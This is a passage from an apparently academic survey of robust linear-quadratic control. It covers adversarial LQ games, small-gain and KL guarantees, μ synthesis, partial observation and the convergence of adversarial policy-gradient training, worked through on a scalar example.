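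The table also shows that the weighted norm doesn't measure tolerance alone. K = −6.6 has a higher norm than the LQR gain but tolerates a larger error in A, because the norm also includes control effort, which is high for this gain. K = −4.6 tolerates an error of 0.37 although its norm is above 1. A gain with a norm above 1 fails against an adversary whose actions carry this particular penalty, but it can still tolerate some model error.

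The small-gain theorem isn't needed for a constant error in A, since adding D to the closed-loop factor shows directly whether the loop is stable. The theorem is useful because the same limit also covers errors that a single number can't describe. Suppose the next state also depends on the state before the current one, through a term 0.7x(t−1) that the nominal model lacks. The error's amplification of 0.7 is below the limit of 0.773 for K\* but above the LQR gain's limit of 0.641. In the long run, deviations shrink by about 4% per step under K\* but grow by about 3.5% per step under the LQR gain.

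A one-step delay in the control is much too large an error for the theorem to cover. The delay acts like a disturbance proportional to the change in the control since the last step. For a state that alternates in sign, this change is twice the control, and under K\* it shifts the next state by 4.95 times the present one, well above the limit of 0.773. As the earlier calculation showed, no gain can stabilise the delayed system.

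The limit applies to the worst error of a given size, so a particular error beyond it may still leave the system stable. For example, if the true A is 1.7, then D = −1, which exceeds the limit of 0.773 in magnitude, but the system is stable because the closed-loop factor is −0.773.

The cost bound from the last section covers only errors with a gain below 1, which for K\* means |D| < 0.582. From a starting state of 1, the bound is 46.3 when the true A is 3.0, and the actual cost is 43.2. When the true A is 3.2, the bound is about 130, nearly twice the actual cost of 66.2. At 3.3 this bound no longer applies, but K\* still stabilises the system at a cost of 98.7, compared with 348.4 for the LQR gain.

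### The model that the adversary imitates

The adversary's equilibrium policy adds 0.1325x to the next state, which has the same effect as raising A from 2.7 to 2.8325. K\* stabilises the system for every A up to 3.473, a model error almost six times as large as the one the adversary creates.

The adversary stops at 2.8325 because pushing harder would increase its penalty more than its gain, but the saddle-point inequality bounds the game's cost under every disturbance, including those a rational adversary wouldn't choose.

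Jongeneel (2019), in *Controlling the Unknown*, reasons that a controller that can handle the adversary's best policy can also handle the policies of a less powerful adversary, and therefore a whole family of models. He then asks exactly which models belong to this family.

### Sets of models for which the game is exact

The small-gain argument shows that K\* is safe for many models, but not that it is the best choice for any given set of them. In *Robust Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Jongeneel, Summers and Mohajerin Esfahani found sets for which K\* is the best choice.

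Write the true matrix as A + CΔ, so that the model error is equivalent to the disturbance w = Δx. For a given gain K, their set contains every Δ for which this disturbance has a total expected energy of at most r. They work with a discount factor γ and random noise, and the set has the form

trace(Δ'ΔΣ) ≤ r, where Σ = γ(A − BK + CΔ)Σ(A − BK + CΔ)' + W₀

The matrix Σ is the sum of the state's discounted covariances over time, and W₀ collects the randomness from the starting state and the noise. The number r works like a radius. A robust controller minimises the worst cost over the set, where the cost is the ordinary one, with no penalty for the adversary.

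Their theorem links this problem to the game. For a given penalty on the adversary's energy, one can solve the game Riccati equation and calculate the energy that the adversary uses at the saddle point. If r equals that energy, the game's gain solves the robust problem exactly, and the adversary's policy gives the worst model in the set. Lowering the penalty never reduces this energy, so a designer who starts with r can find the matching penalty by bisection.

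The scalar system without noise or discounting works the same way. From a starting state of 1, the adversary uses an energy of 0.896. With K\*, the set for r = 0.896 contains all values of A from 2.559 to 2.8325. The agent's cost is highest at A = 2.8325, where it is 35.83. No other gain has a lower worst-case cost over its own set.

Each controller has its own set of models because the energy of w = Δx depends on how quickly the controller brings the state to zero. With the LQR gain, the same r gives values of A from 2.561 to 2.824. If the designer instead fixes the interval from 2.559 to 2.8325 in advance, K\* is not quite the best gain. An ordinary LQR design for A = 2.8325 gives K ≈ −5.53 and a worst-case cost of 35.82. The difference is negligible in this example, but it shows that the theorem is exact for the controller's own set, not for an interval fixed in advance. Jongeneel and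 colleagues acknowledge that the designer learns which models the set contains only after solving the problem.

Not every radius r has a matching penalty. In the scalar system, the adversary's energy approaches 6.63 as the penalty falls to its critical value of 0.8325, where the worst model is A ≈ 3.06. The theorem therefore covers radii below 6.63 and does not settle larger ones. Because of the discount, the discounted version doesn't guarantee stability. It also considers only linear policies.

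With several state variables, the sets can be non-convex. Jongeneel and colleagues construct two 3 × 3 systems in the same set that are both stable, with all eigenvalues equal to 0.5 after scaling for the discount. The average of the two matrices has eigenvalues of 4.5 and −1.5, so it is unstable and lies outside the set. Engineers usually describe uncertainty as a ball or an ellipsoid around the estimated matrices, which may fit the set badly. Jongeneel derives a ball that always fits inside the set, but it tends to be small.

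How useful this is in practice depends on whether the estimate of A is too small or too large. When the adversary can push every state variable separately, the sum of the squared entries of A is almost always larger in its model than in the nominal one. The scalar adversary also increases A, from 2.7 to 2.8325. The game therefore prepares the agent for estimates of A that are too small.

Jongeneel and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with three state variables. They estimated the model from short runs by least squares and then, for each estimate, picked the radius that worked best on the true system. A real designer couldn't do this without knowing the true system, so the results are upper limits on what the method could gain. With B known and ordinary least squares, the game's controller improved the average cost by at most about 0.15% over the nominal one, and the best radius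 was zero in more than 55% of cases. With regularised least squares, which shrinks the estimated matrices towards zero, the improvement reached 12%. That figure is relative to the nominal controller for the same shrunken estimate, which may be no better than a nominal controller designed without regularisation.

### The guarantee in the Kullback-Leibler version

The KL version gives the same gain a different guarantee, about the expected cost when the noise has the wrong distribution. Let p be the nominal distribution of w and q(t) its true distribution at time t, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The variational formula holds for every q. Applied to the cost from the next state onwards, it gives the same kind of one-step inequality as in the game, with τKL in place of w'Rw w and one extra constant. Adding up N steps under K\* gives

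E[Σ cost(t)] ≤ x(0)'Px(0) + Nc + τ E[Σ KL(q(t)‖p)]

where the expectation uses the true distribution and c is the constant per step from the KL problem, 0.954σ² in the scalar system. In the long run, the average cost per step is at most c plus τ times the average divergence per step.

If the true noise variance is twice the nominal one, the divergence is 0.153 per step. With τ = 4.1472σ², the bound on the average cost is then 1.59σ², and the actual average is 1.48σ². The energy bound treats all the noise as a disturbance and gives 4.15σ², or 2.35σ² after multiplying by the squared norm. The KL bound is tighter because it counts only the difference between the true and nominal noise.

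The guarantee also covers errors in A, which shift the mean of the noise by an amount proportional to the state. If the true A is 3.0, the penalty τKL in each step is about 27% of the agent's cost in that step. Moving this penalty to the left-hand side, as in the small-gain argument, bounds the average cost by 0.954σ²/(1 − 0.266) ≈ 1.30σ². The actual average cost is 0.97σ².

Unlike the energy bound, the KL bound limits only the average cost, so a single run can exceed it. The KL bound can also be infinite, and so guarantee nothing, even when the disturbance is easy to handle. If the real system has no noise, the true distribution puts all its probability on w = 0, and its divergence from any Gaussian is infinite. A constant disturbance also makes the divergence infinite. The energy bound can be used in these cases because the gain is the same in both problems. Cui and colleagues conclude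 from this that the risk-sensitive controller, which is optimal for a nominal model with random noise, also keeps the system stable under model errors that satisfy the small-gain condition.

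## What the guarantee costs and where it does not apply

A controller designed for an adversary performs slightly worse than the LQR controller when the nominal model is correct. A gain's nominal performance loss is its cost on the nominal model minus that of the LQR gain, which has the lowest possible cost. In the scalar system without disturbances, the cost per unit of squared initial state is about 32.22 for the LQR gain, 32.90 for the game gain K\* and 37.00 for K = −6. The table lists the loss and the largest error in A that each gain tolerates, for several values of the disturbance penalty.

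| Price Rw | K | Nominal cost | Loss | Largest error in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | −5.2025 | 32.22 | 0 | 0.641 |
| 10 | −5.2607 | 32.24 | 0.03 (0.1%) | 0.667 |
| 4.5 | −5.3336 | 32.36 | 0.14 (0.4%) | 0.700 |
| 2.0736 | −5.4957 | 32.90 | 0.68 (2.1%) | 0.773 |
| 1 | −5.8497 | 35.38 | 3.17 (9.8%) | 0.932 |
| 0.8325 (limit) | −6 | 37.00 | 4.78 (14.9%) | 1.000 |

The first increments of robustness are nearly free. K\* tolerates 21% more error in A than the LQR gain for 2.1% more nominal cost, while K = −6 tolerates 56% more for 14.9%. An exact formula that Lee and colleagues use in their 2022 paper explains the pattern. If K₀ is the LQR gain and P the LQR solution, then

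loss = trace[ Σ_K (K − K₀)'(Ru + B'PB)(K − K₀) ]

where Σ_K is the sum of the state's covariances over time under the gain K. For K\* this is 1.054 × 0.293² × 7.52 ≈ 0.68. The loss grows with the square of the change in the gain, because the LQR gain sits at the bottom of the cost curve, whereas the tolerance grows in proportion to the change. At high prices, doubling the price therefore cuts the loss to a quarter but the extra tolerance only to a half.

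The nominal loss applies only when the model is exactly right. K\* has a lower cost than the LQR gain once the true A exceeds about 2.757, which is just 2% above the nominal value. If the error goes the other way, the loss is larger than the nominal one. With a true A of 2.4, K\* has a cost of 31.37, 11% more than the LQR gain's 28.16.

### Systems that are hard to control

Lee and colleagues ask how large the loss can be in general. They let the disturbance act on every state variable (C = I), set the price to Rw = rI and add noise of variance σ² to each state variable. For large r, their upper bound on the loss is proportional to σ²/(r²ν). The number ν measures controllability. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian

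BB' + ABB'A' + A²BB'(A²)' + …

summed over a few steps, and it is small if there is some direction in which the control can hardly move the state. Their lower bound is proportional to σ²η²/r², where η is large if disturbances can push the LQR-controlled system far in some direction.

The proof of the upper bound treats the adversary as a change in the model. The adversary's best reply multiplies the undisturbed next state by a fixed matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying A and B by that matrix. In the scalar example, the factor is 1.58. The proof then bounds how much such a change can alter the Riccati solution, which is most sensitive when the system is hard to control.

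The bounds capture trends in the loss better than its size. In the scalar example, with a penalty on the adversary of 2.0736, the lower bound is 0.27, while the true loss is 0.68. The upper bound applies only when the penalty is above about 4.6. Lee and colleagues derive similar bounds for state estimation in their 2023 paper. In a scalar test, their upper bound followed the right trend but was several orders of magnitude too high.

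Their simulations support the trend. In one system with two state variables, the control moves the second variable directly and the first only through a coupling ρ. When ρ is small, the system is hard to control, and the gap in nominal cost between the robust controller and LQR was wide. The gap narrowed steadily as ρ rose, but the costs themselves eventually stopped improving because a stronger coupling also amplifies disturbances.

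The 2022 paper also compares four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. The LQR controller performed best under plain Gaussian noise, with the game controller close behind. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly as a sine wave, the game controller beat LQR, a pure H-infinity design and a mixed design. It also performed best against a worst-case adversary, but that result is not very informative because the designers had optimised it for exactly this adversary. The drifting mean is the better test, although it is only one disturbance on one aircraft model.

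### Errors with a structure

A common objection to the game is that it makes the agent too cautious. The adversary may use any disturbance that enters through C, and the small-gain guarantee covers any error of a given size, including errors that mix signals in ways no real fault would. For example, a robot with two motors may have an error in the strength of each motor. Neither error feeds the first motor's command into the second, but the guarantee also covers errors that do.

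Engineers call uncertainty structured when it consists of separate errors that each affect a known part of the system. Suppose that each error turns a signal v into a disturbance w, so that w₁ = δ₁v₁ and w₂ = δ₂v₂, and that the controlled system amplifies w₂ into v₁ by a factor of 4 and w₁ into v₂ by a factor of 0.01. The system's norm is then 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 1/4. The limit is this low because the theorem also allows for an error that feeds v₁ into w₂, and an error of that kind with size 1/4 would bring the loop to the edge of instability. Neither error in this example does that, so the only possible loop passes through both, with a total amplification of 0.04δ₁δ₂. The system is therefore stable as long as both errors stay below 5, twenty times the small-gain limit.

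Changing the units, a technique called D-scaling, recovers the lost factor. Multiplying both v₁ and w₁ by a number d preserves the equation w₁ = δ₁v₁, with the same δ₁, but changes the two amplifications to 4d and 0.01/d. At d = 0.05 both equal 0.2, and the small-gain theorem then allows errors up to 5. With more channels, d becomes a matrix D that must commute with every allowed error.

The structured singular value μ also accounts for performance. It is the smallest number m such that, for every structured error with a gain of at most 1/m, the system is stable and amplifies outside disturbances by at most m. Computing μ exactly is hard in general, but the lowest norm over all scalings D is an upper bound, which is exact if the errors may change with time. μ synthesis is the search for the controller K with the lowest μ, usually by DK-iteration, which alternates between finding the best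 K for a fixed D and the best D for that K. Each step is a convex problem, but the iteration may not reach the best pair.

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) carries out this procedure using simulated runs, without the system matrices.

1. Estimate the norm m of the current scaled system from simulations, and raise the estimate slightly.
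2. Solve the LQ game at the corresponding price by adversarial training. The solution is a gain well inside the set of gains whose norm is below m.
3. Estimate the norm of the new gain, which should be lower, and repeat until the norm stops falling.

The D step adjusts the scaling by small trial changes. For errors in motor strength, the scaling changes only the penalty weights in the game. The weight on the agent's effort becomes Ru + D², and the adversary's weights are m²D² for imitating a motor error and m² for an outside disturbance. The same game can therefore handle structured errors if its penalty weights differ between channels and an outer loop tunes them.

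Keivan and colleagues tested the method on two masses joined by a spring, with a motor on each mass and 25% uncertainty in each motor. After five rounds, the bound on μ was within 2% of the one that ordinary DK-iteration finds from the known model. The run took about 2,500 policy updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, far longer than the model-based calculation. They do not prove that the whole procedure converges. The procedure also needs a simulator in which the algorithm can inject disturbances wherever the errors act, so someone must still specify where that is.

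The objection does not apply to the scalar system when only A is wrong, because a constant error at the small-gain limit already destroys stability.

### Random parameters alongside the adversary

*Policy Iteration for Linear Quadratic Games with Stochastic Parameters* (Gravell, Ganapathy and Summers, 2020) handles structure differently, by keeping the adversary and also making the system matrices random. At each step the matrix A becomes A + αA₁, where A₁ marks the uncertain entries and α is a new random number with mean zero. B and C can vary in the same way. Domain randomization, a similar practice in machine learning, randomly changes the simulator's parameters during training.

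The random parameters cover parametric errors, such as a wrong spring constant or motor strength, where the designer knows which number is in doubt. The adversary covers everything without a parameter of its own, such as neglected dynamics or bounded nonlinearities. The solution still comes from a Riccati equation, with an extra term vA₁'PA₁ for a random parameter of variance v in A. Stability now means that the expected squared state goes to zero. In one dimension, this requires v plus the square of the closed-loop factor to be below 1.

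In the scalar system, a random A with a standard deviation of 0.61 and no adversary leads to a gain of −5.4957, the same as an adversary with a penalty of 2.0736. Randomness in B with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 22% of B, moves the gain slightly towards less control, from −5.20 to −5.19, because each control now adds noise in proportion to its size. The adversary always moves this system's gain the other way, towards −6.

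Errors redrawn at each step are also a milder test than a constant error, because they partly cancel. K\* keeps the expected squared state bounded when random errors in A have a standard deviation of up to 0.97, but not when A has a constant error of 0.773.

In their experiment, the true system has two masses linked by a spring, and a second spring pushes the first mass away from its wall. The nominal model leaves out the second mass, and its repulsive spring is 30% too weak and its motor 20% too strong. The table gives the factor by which the state of the true system eventually grows or shrinks at each step.

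| Design | Growth factor on the true system |
|---|---|
| No control | 1.570 |
| LQR on the nominal model | 1.031 |
| Random parameters only | 1.021 |
| Adversary only | 1.018 |
| Both | 0.994 |
| LQR with full knowledge of the true system | 0.965 |

Only the combined design stabilised the system without knowledge of the true model. It did so narrowly, and its cost was about ten times that of the fully informed controller. Gravell and colleagues conclude that the combination is more robust than either part alone.

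However, the comparison depends on the disturbance penalty, which is 7 for both designs with an adversary. Solving the nominal game with a penalty of 2 and no random parameters gives gains of about −2.37 on position and −2.24 on velocity, close to the combined design's −2.3 and −2.1. These gains also stabilise the true system, with a factor of about 0.99. The experiment shows that random parameters help when the adversary is too weak, but a stronger adversary would also have worked. A penalty of 2 is only about 10% above the critical value for this model, so the adversary can't be made much stronger than that.

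### Errors that do not enter through C

The small-gain guarantee covers only model errors whose effects the adversary could reproduce. Suppose there are two separate copies of the scalar system, each with its own control, and the adversary can disturb only the first. The game gives the first copy a gain of −5.4957 and the second the LQR gain of −5.2025. An error of 0.7 in the second copy's A makes that copy unstable, however small the penalty on the disturbance, because the adversary cannot act on that copy.

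The simplest remedy is to add columns to C. If the adversary can push both copies, both get the gain K\* and incur its nominal loss. Lee and colleagues did this in a cart-pole simulation, letting the adversary act on all states and measurements to cover the error of a linear model. The added directions make the adversary stronger at a given penalty, so the critical penalty can rise and the agent may have to guard against disturbances that never occur. Random parameters are more selective, since the matrix A₁ can mark entries that no disturbance through C could reproduce.

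Neither reply helps if the nominal state leaves out a variable the controller needs, such as the previous control when there is a one-step delay. The designer then has to add the missing variable to the state.

### Choosing the price

The critical penalty on the adversary, which is the lowest that can work, can be computed from the nominal model, but the model's error cannot. In the two-mass experiment, a penalty of 7 failed without random parameters and a penalty of 2 succeeded, but nothing in the two-state nominal model distinguishes the two values.

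If the designer can bound the error, that bound determines the price. If A in the scalar system may be wrong by just under 0.7, the table at the start of this section shows that a price of 4.5 is enough, with a nominal loss of 0.4%. A designer who picked 1 to be safe would lose 9.8%. With structured errors, DK-iteration computes the prices from the stated size of each error, such as the 25% for each motor.

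Lee and colleagues limit the adversary's average energy and find the penalty on that energy by bisection, but the designer still has to choose the limit. Their results on controllability indicate that this choice matters most when the control can't easily move the state in every direction. Setting the penalty somewhat too low may then hurt performance considerably, so measuring the real error is worth more effort. When the control can move the state easily in every direction, the same mistake does little harm.

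### When the state is only partly observed

Everything so far assumes that the agent sees the exact state. Real sensors are noisy and often measure only some of the variables. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the standard extension of LQR to this case. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and the controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate. This combination is optimal for the nominal model with Gaussian noise.

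In continuous time, an LQR controller that knows the exact state is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the motors lose up to half their strength or become arbitrarily stronger. Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG control has no such guarantee. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through his counterexample.

His system has two state variables. The first changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ and the second at the rate x₂ + u, noise enters both, and a noisy sensor measures only x₁. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the intensity of the noise in the state. The optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimates, with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real motor delivers m times the commanded force, stability requires

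m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 1, a motor 6% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable, and with q = σ = 10,000, 0.01% is enough. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the same gain with q = 1 would keep the system stable for every m above 0.47. The filter removes this margin because it uses the wrong motor strength to predict the effect of each command, and the controller then acts on the wrong estimate.

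One remedy, which Doyle suggested, is to design the filter for more noise than really exists. The effect depends on where the extra noise enters. Raising σ in his example makes the margin worse, but if the designer assumes that the noise enters with the motor's force, the upper limit on m with q = 1 rises from 1.08 at an intensity of 1 to about 6 at an intensity of a million. A filter designed this way gives more weight to its measurements, so it also passes more sensor noise into the control.

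The other reply is to extend the game, as Lee and colleagues did in the 2023 paper by letting the adversary disturb the measurements as well as the state. A controller with a finite worst-case cost in this game again limits how much the system amplifies disturbances, so the small-gain argument applies to errors in both channels. The lowest penalty the designer can place on the disturbances while keeping that cost finite depends on the system, and no robustness margin holds for every system.

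The solution is also harder to compute. In LQG control, the filter and the gain can be computed separately, but here their equations are coupled because the adversary's best disturbance depends on both the estimation error and the future cost. Lee and colleagues know of no method that provably solves the coupled equations. They alternate between solving the parts of the problem, which works well in their examples.

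Partial observation can also raise the nominal loss. In the system with the coupling ρ, when the sensor measures only the first variable, a small ρ makes the second variable hard to observe and the first hard to control. These two effects compounded in the simulations.

The cart-and-pole test is more realistic. A camera tracks one point on a pole of length 1, and the pole's angle is harder to infer from a lower point. Lee and colleagues designed the controllers on a linear, discrete-time model and ran them on the nonlinear equations, with a little motor noise and no adversary. The game controller had a clearly lower cost than LQG at heights of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, and its advantage was largest at 0.85. An older mixed design did about equally well, so the result supports robust design in general more than this game in particular.

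## Whether adversarial training finds the saddle point

If the matrices are known, the game Riccati equation gives K\* directly. RARL has no such equation, so it trains the agent and the adversary in turns, in the hope that both settle at the saddle point. In the LQ game, the outcome can be compared with K\*, as Zhang and colleagues did in their 2020 paper for the scalar system used throughout. Training in turns can fail on this system, even with exact gradients and tiny steps.

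### The gradients of the game

When both players use linear policies, the cost depends only on the two gains:

J(K, L) = E[ x(0)'P_KL x(0) ]

Here P_KL solves the linear equation given earlier for a fixed pair of gains. Equations of this type are called Lyapunov equations. Write A_KL = A − BK − CL for the closed-loop matrix, and Σ_KL for the expected sum of x(t)x(t)' over a run. The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues derives the gradients, which simplify to

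∇_K J = 2[ Ru K − B'P_KL A_KL ] Σ_KL

∇_L J = −2[ Rw L + C'P_KL A_KL ] Σ_KL

Each bracket compares the immediate penalty for slightly more effort by a player with the effect of that effort on later costs. The agent updates K by gradient descent, and the adversary updates L by gradient ascent. Most of the results below use the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of Σ_KL, leaving twice the bracket. An algorithm can estimate both the gradient and Σ_KL from simulated runs.

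The cost is not convex in K for every L, nor concave in L for every K, so general optimisation theory provides few guarantees. Bu and colleagues note that the set of stabilising pairs is usually not convex either, but it is connected, so there is at least a path of small steps within it from any stabilising pair to the saddle point.

If the starting state varies in every direction, Σ_KL is invertible, and both gradients are zero only when both brackets are zero. Substituting those two conditions into the Lyapunov equation turns it into the game Riccati equation, which has only one stabilising solution. So if the positivity condition holds, there are no false solutions where training could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues include this condition in their 2021 version of the result. It matters because, in the scalar system with a disturbance penalty of 0.8, both gradients are zero at K ≈ −6.04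 and L ≈ 2.52 even though no saddle point exists.

This result identifies where training can stop. It doesn't guarantee that training gets there.

### An adversary with no best response

Zhang and colleagues start from K = −4.6 and L = 0. The gain stabilises the system, with a closed-loop factor of 0.63, but its weighted H-infinity norm is 1.325, so it isn't robustly stabilising. In their version of RARL the adversary trains first. With K held at −4.6, the game's cost from a state of 1 is

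J = (22.16 − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²)

The numerator is the cost of one step, and the denominator measures how fast the state decays to zero. The table compares this gain with the saddle-point gain.

| Adversary's gain L | Game cost with K = −4.6 | Game cost with K\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 51.3 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 102.6 | 31.7 |
| 2.4 | 513.4 | 29.4 |
| 2.467 | infinite | 28.9 |

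The adversary's payoff against K\* peaks at L = 0.883 and then falls, because the penalty grows faster than the damage. Its payoff against K = −4.6 keeps rising until L ≈ 2.467, where the closed-loop factor reaches 1 and the state no longer decays to zero. Gradient ascent therefore drives L to the edge of stability. Zhang and colleagues found this even with steps as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so large steps are not the cause.

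With one state variable, the robust stability condition requires the adversary's penalty to exceed the agent's cost per step before L reaches the edge of stability in either direction. Against K\*, the upper edge lies at L ≈ 5.15, where the penalty is 55.1 times the squared state and the agent's cost is 31.2 times. The game's cost therefore falls to minus infinity near the edge, which keeps the adversary away from it. Against K = −4.6, the penalty at the edge is 12.6 times the squared state and the agent's cost is 22.2 times, so the penalty does not keep the adversary away.

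Monitoring the cost does not reliably detect the problem. Bu and colleagues point out that an unstable pair can have a finite cost in this game. With K = −4.6 and L ≈ 3.27, for example, the adversary's penalty equals the agent's cost at every step, so the total is exactly zero even though the state grows by 12% per step.

### An agent that profits from instability

Starting from a robustly stabilising gain prevents that failure but can lead to another. The gain K = −6.6 has a norm of about 0.95, so the adversary has a best response, L = −2.5606. L is negative because the agent overshoots. Under K = −6.6 alone, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.27 at the next step, and the adversary pushes it further, to −0.654.

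Now the adversary's gain stays fixed and the agent trains. The agent faces a system with two changes. The adversary's push has the same effect as lowering A from 2.7 to 2.316, and the adversary pays 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ 13.6 times the squared state at every step. Since this payment counts in the agent's favour, the effective price of a deviation is

1 − 13.6 ≈ −12.6

The agent now gains from a large state, as long as it doesn't use too much control. The game's cost falls from 54.1 at K = −6.6 to 12.5 at −5, 4.6 at −4 and −19.7 at −3.1. As K approaches −2.924, the closed-loop factor approaches 1 and the cost goes to minus infinity, so it has no minimum. Once K reaches −3.78, the gain no longer stabilises the nominal system, and only the adversary's input keeps the state from growing. Zhang and colleagues again confirmed that an extremely small step doesn't help.

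Against L\*, the agent can use instability to lower its cost only by leaving the set of stabilising policies. Against L = −2.5606, it can lower its cost without limit using only policies that, paired with this L, keep the system stable. The agent's cost has a finite minimum over stabilising gains only when L is between about −2.22 and 3.50.

The failure also affects starting gains that look safer. From K = −6.5, the adversary's best response is L ≈ −1.66, which lies inside that range, and the agent's best response is then K ≈ −4.31. This gain is no longer robustly stabilising, so the adversary's next turn has no solution. Iterating the scalar formulas shows that full training in turns works from gains between about −6.26 and −4.95 but fails from the remaining robustly stabilising gains, between about −6.66 and −6.26.

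### The order and length of the turns

In both examples the adversary trains first. Pinto and colleagues let the agent go first, and in this system that makes a large difference. If L starts at 0 and the agent trains fully, it reaches the LQR gain of −5.2025 from either starting point. This gain is robustly stabilising at a price of 2.0736. From there the agent's gain after successive rounds is

−5.20, −5.66, −5.41, −5.54, …

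and it approaches K\* = −5.4957. Each round reverses the sign of the error and roughly halves it.

This success depends on the penalty on the adversary's disturbance. Below 1.54, the LQR gain is not robustly stabilising, so training fails on the adversary's first turn. Below about 1.47, training fails even when it starts next to the saddle point. A small error in K changes the adversary's best response, which changes the agent's best response, and the error is larger after a full round than before. This happens because a lower penalty makes the adversary respond more strongly to each change in K. The critical penalty is 0.8325, so between that value and about 1.47 the saddle point exists, but full training in turns moves away from it.

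Shorter turns often work better. Zhang and colleagues also tried one natural-gradient step per turn, and simultaneous steps by both players with the same step size. Both variants worked well from robustly stabilising starts, and sometimes worked from other starts. For example, with K = −4.6 and L = 0, simultaneous small steps approach the saddle point because the agent's gain becomes safe before the adversary can exploit its weakness. But Zhang and colleagues also found that training sometimes failed from a robustly stabilising start when the adversary took a few steps per turn, and they leave open which starting points these simpler methods need.

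### A full response to every small step

The algorithm for which the 2020 paper proves convergence has two loops. In the inner loop, the adversary trains until it reaches its best response L(K) to the agent's current gain. In the outer loop, the agent takes a single natural-gradient step against that response:

K_new = K − 2η[ (Ru + B'P̃_K B)K − B'P̃_K A ]

The adversary then trains again from the start. P̃_K is the inflated worst-case cost matrix from the game, so the agent descends its worst-case cost. The agent can use the ordinary gradient with L held fixed, without calculating how L(K) will respond to its step, because a small change in L has no first-order effect on the cost at a best response.

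The agent never minimises fully against a fixed adversary, and so it never pursues the misleading reward for a large state. Its step size must satisfy

η ≤ 1 / (2‖Ru + B'P̃_K B‖)

where the norm is the largest eigenvalue and K is the starting gain. To see why this keeps K robustly stabilising, write E for the bracket in the update and G for Ru + B'P̃_K B. Insert the new gain into the worst-case cost equation of the old one. The right-hand side changes by

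−4ηE'E + 4η²E'GE

The step-size condition makes the second term at most half the size of the first, so the change is at most −2ηE'E, which is negative semidefinite. The old matrix P_K is therefore an upper bound on the new gain's worst-case cost. It certifies the new gain much like the matrices in the bounded real lemma, though a full proof needs an extra perturbation argument because the inequality may not be strict.

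The new worst-case cost matrix is then no larger than the old one in any direction, so Rw − C'P_K C can only grow, which makes the positivity condition easier to satisfy. P̃_K also shrinks, so a step size that works for the starting gain works throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why an ordinary gradient step lacks this guarantee when there are several state variables. The step lowers the average cost over starting states, but it may raise the cost from a particular state and may push the gain out of the robustly stabilising set. This risk is smaller in the LQR because the cost goes to infinity at the edge of the stabilising set, so descent with small enough steps stays inside. The worst-case cost has no such barrier. In the scalar system, it is about 48.4 just inside the edge at K ≈ −4.95 and infinite just outside.

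Starting from K = −6.6, the largest permitted step is η ≈ 0.018. The first four steps give gains of −5.78, −5.66, −5.59 and −5.55, while the worst-case cost from a state of 1 falls from 54.1 to 35.0 and then towards 33.97. The same starting point led to instability when the players took turns training fully.

The proven rate is O(1/N), meaning that the squared size of the natural gradient, averaged over the first N steps, is at most a constant divided by N. This holds because each step lowers the worst-case cost by at least a fixed multiple of that squared size, and the total possible reduction is finite. Near the saddle point, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, about 0.6 in the scalar example. Multiplying the natural gradient by the inverse of G as well gives the Gauss-Newton method, which is faster still. With η = 1/2, its iterates go from −6.6 to −5.782, −5.517 and −5.496,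 within 0.0002 of K\* after three steps.

The inner loop is an LQR problem for the adversary, but its state cost has the wrong sign, so the usual stability proof doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues adapt an argument by Bu and colleagues to show that if K is robustly stabilising, natural-gradient steps from L = 0 keep the pair (K, L) stable and converge at a linear rate.

### Finding a robust starting gain

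The double-loop method must start from a robustly stabilising gain. To find one, Zhang and colleagues take any stabilising gain K and lower its weighted H-infinity norm until it drops below 1. They change each entry of K slightly in both directions, compare the two norms, and move K in the direction that reduces the norm.

For K = −4.6, Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 0.007. The H-infinity norm falls from 1.325 and drops below 1 at K ≈ −4.95, which by calculation takes about 55 steps. Starting from the improved gain, even the simpler scheme, in which each player takes one step per turn, converged to the saddle point. If the matrices are unknown, the norm has to be estimated from experiments. Zhang and colleagues made the procedure work with noisy estimates in simulations but left its theoretical guarantees to future work. The norm isn't smooth everywhere, and if the penalty on the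 adversary's input is below its critical value, no gain can bring the norm below 1.

Another way to reach K\* is to start with a larger penalty on the adversary's disturbance and then lower it. The gain −4.6 becomes robustly stabilising once the penalty exceeds 3.64, so the double-loop method can start from it at a penalty of 4. That run converges to K ≈ −5.35, which is robustly stabilising at a penalty of 2.0736. A second run at 2.0736 then leads to K\*. Keivan and colleagues similarly lower the penalty each round in their procedure for structured errors.

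Both approaches still need a gain that stabilises the system without an adversary, which is a substantial requirement for a robot that can't yet stand.

### The adversary in the outer loop

The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues reversed the loops. The agent trains fully in the inner loop, and the adversary takes one step in the outer loop. At that time it was unclear which condition on K would keep the system stable if the agent led, and the reversed order has an attractive inner problem. For a fixed L, the agent faces an ordinary LQR with dynamics A − CL and state cost Q − L'Rw L. To keep this state cost positive definite, the method moves L back after each step to the nearest point of the set

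Q − L'Rw L ≥ ζI

for a small positive ζ. This operation is a projection.

The projection excludes the saddle point of the running example because it requires |L| < 0.694, and L\* is 0.883. The adversary's gain then stops near 0.694, and the agent ends at K ≈ −5.44 instead of −5.4957. The difference is small here, but the algorithm has solved a different problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the saddle point may lie outside the projection set, and report that their simulations often converged without the projection.

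Bu and colleagues object to the projection for two more reasons. The designer has to know a suitable ζ in advance, and a positive definite state cost doesn't ensure that the agent can stabilise the system A − CL. They prove that the projection isn't needed if the adversary takes natural-gradient steps of limited size. The value of the agent's inner problem then rises steadily towards the value of the game, and every inner problem along the way has a stabilising solution, even when the state cost is not positive definite. They also prove convergence with the agent in the outer loop.

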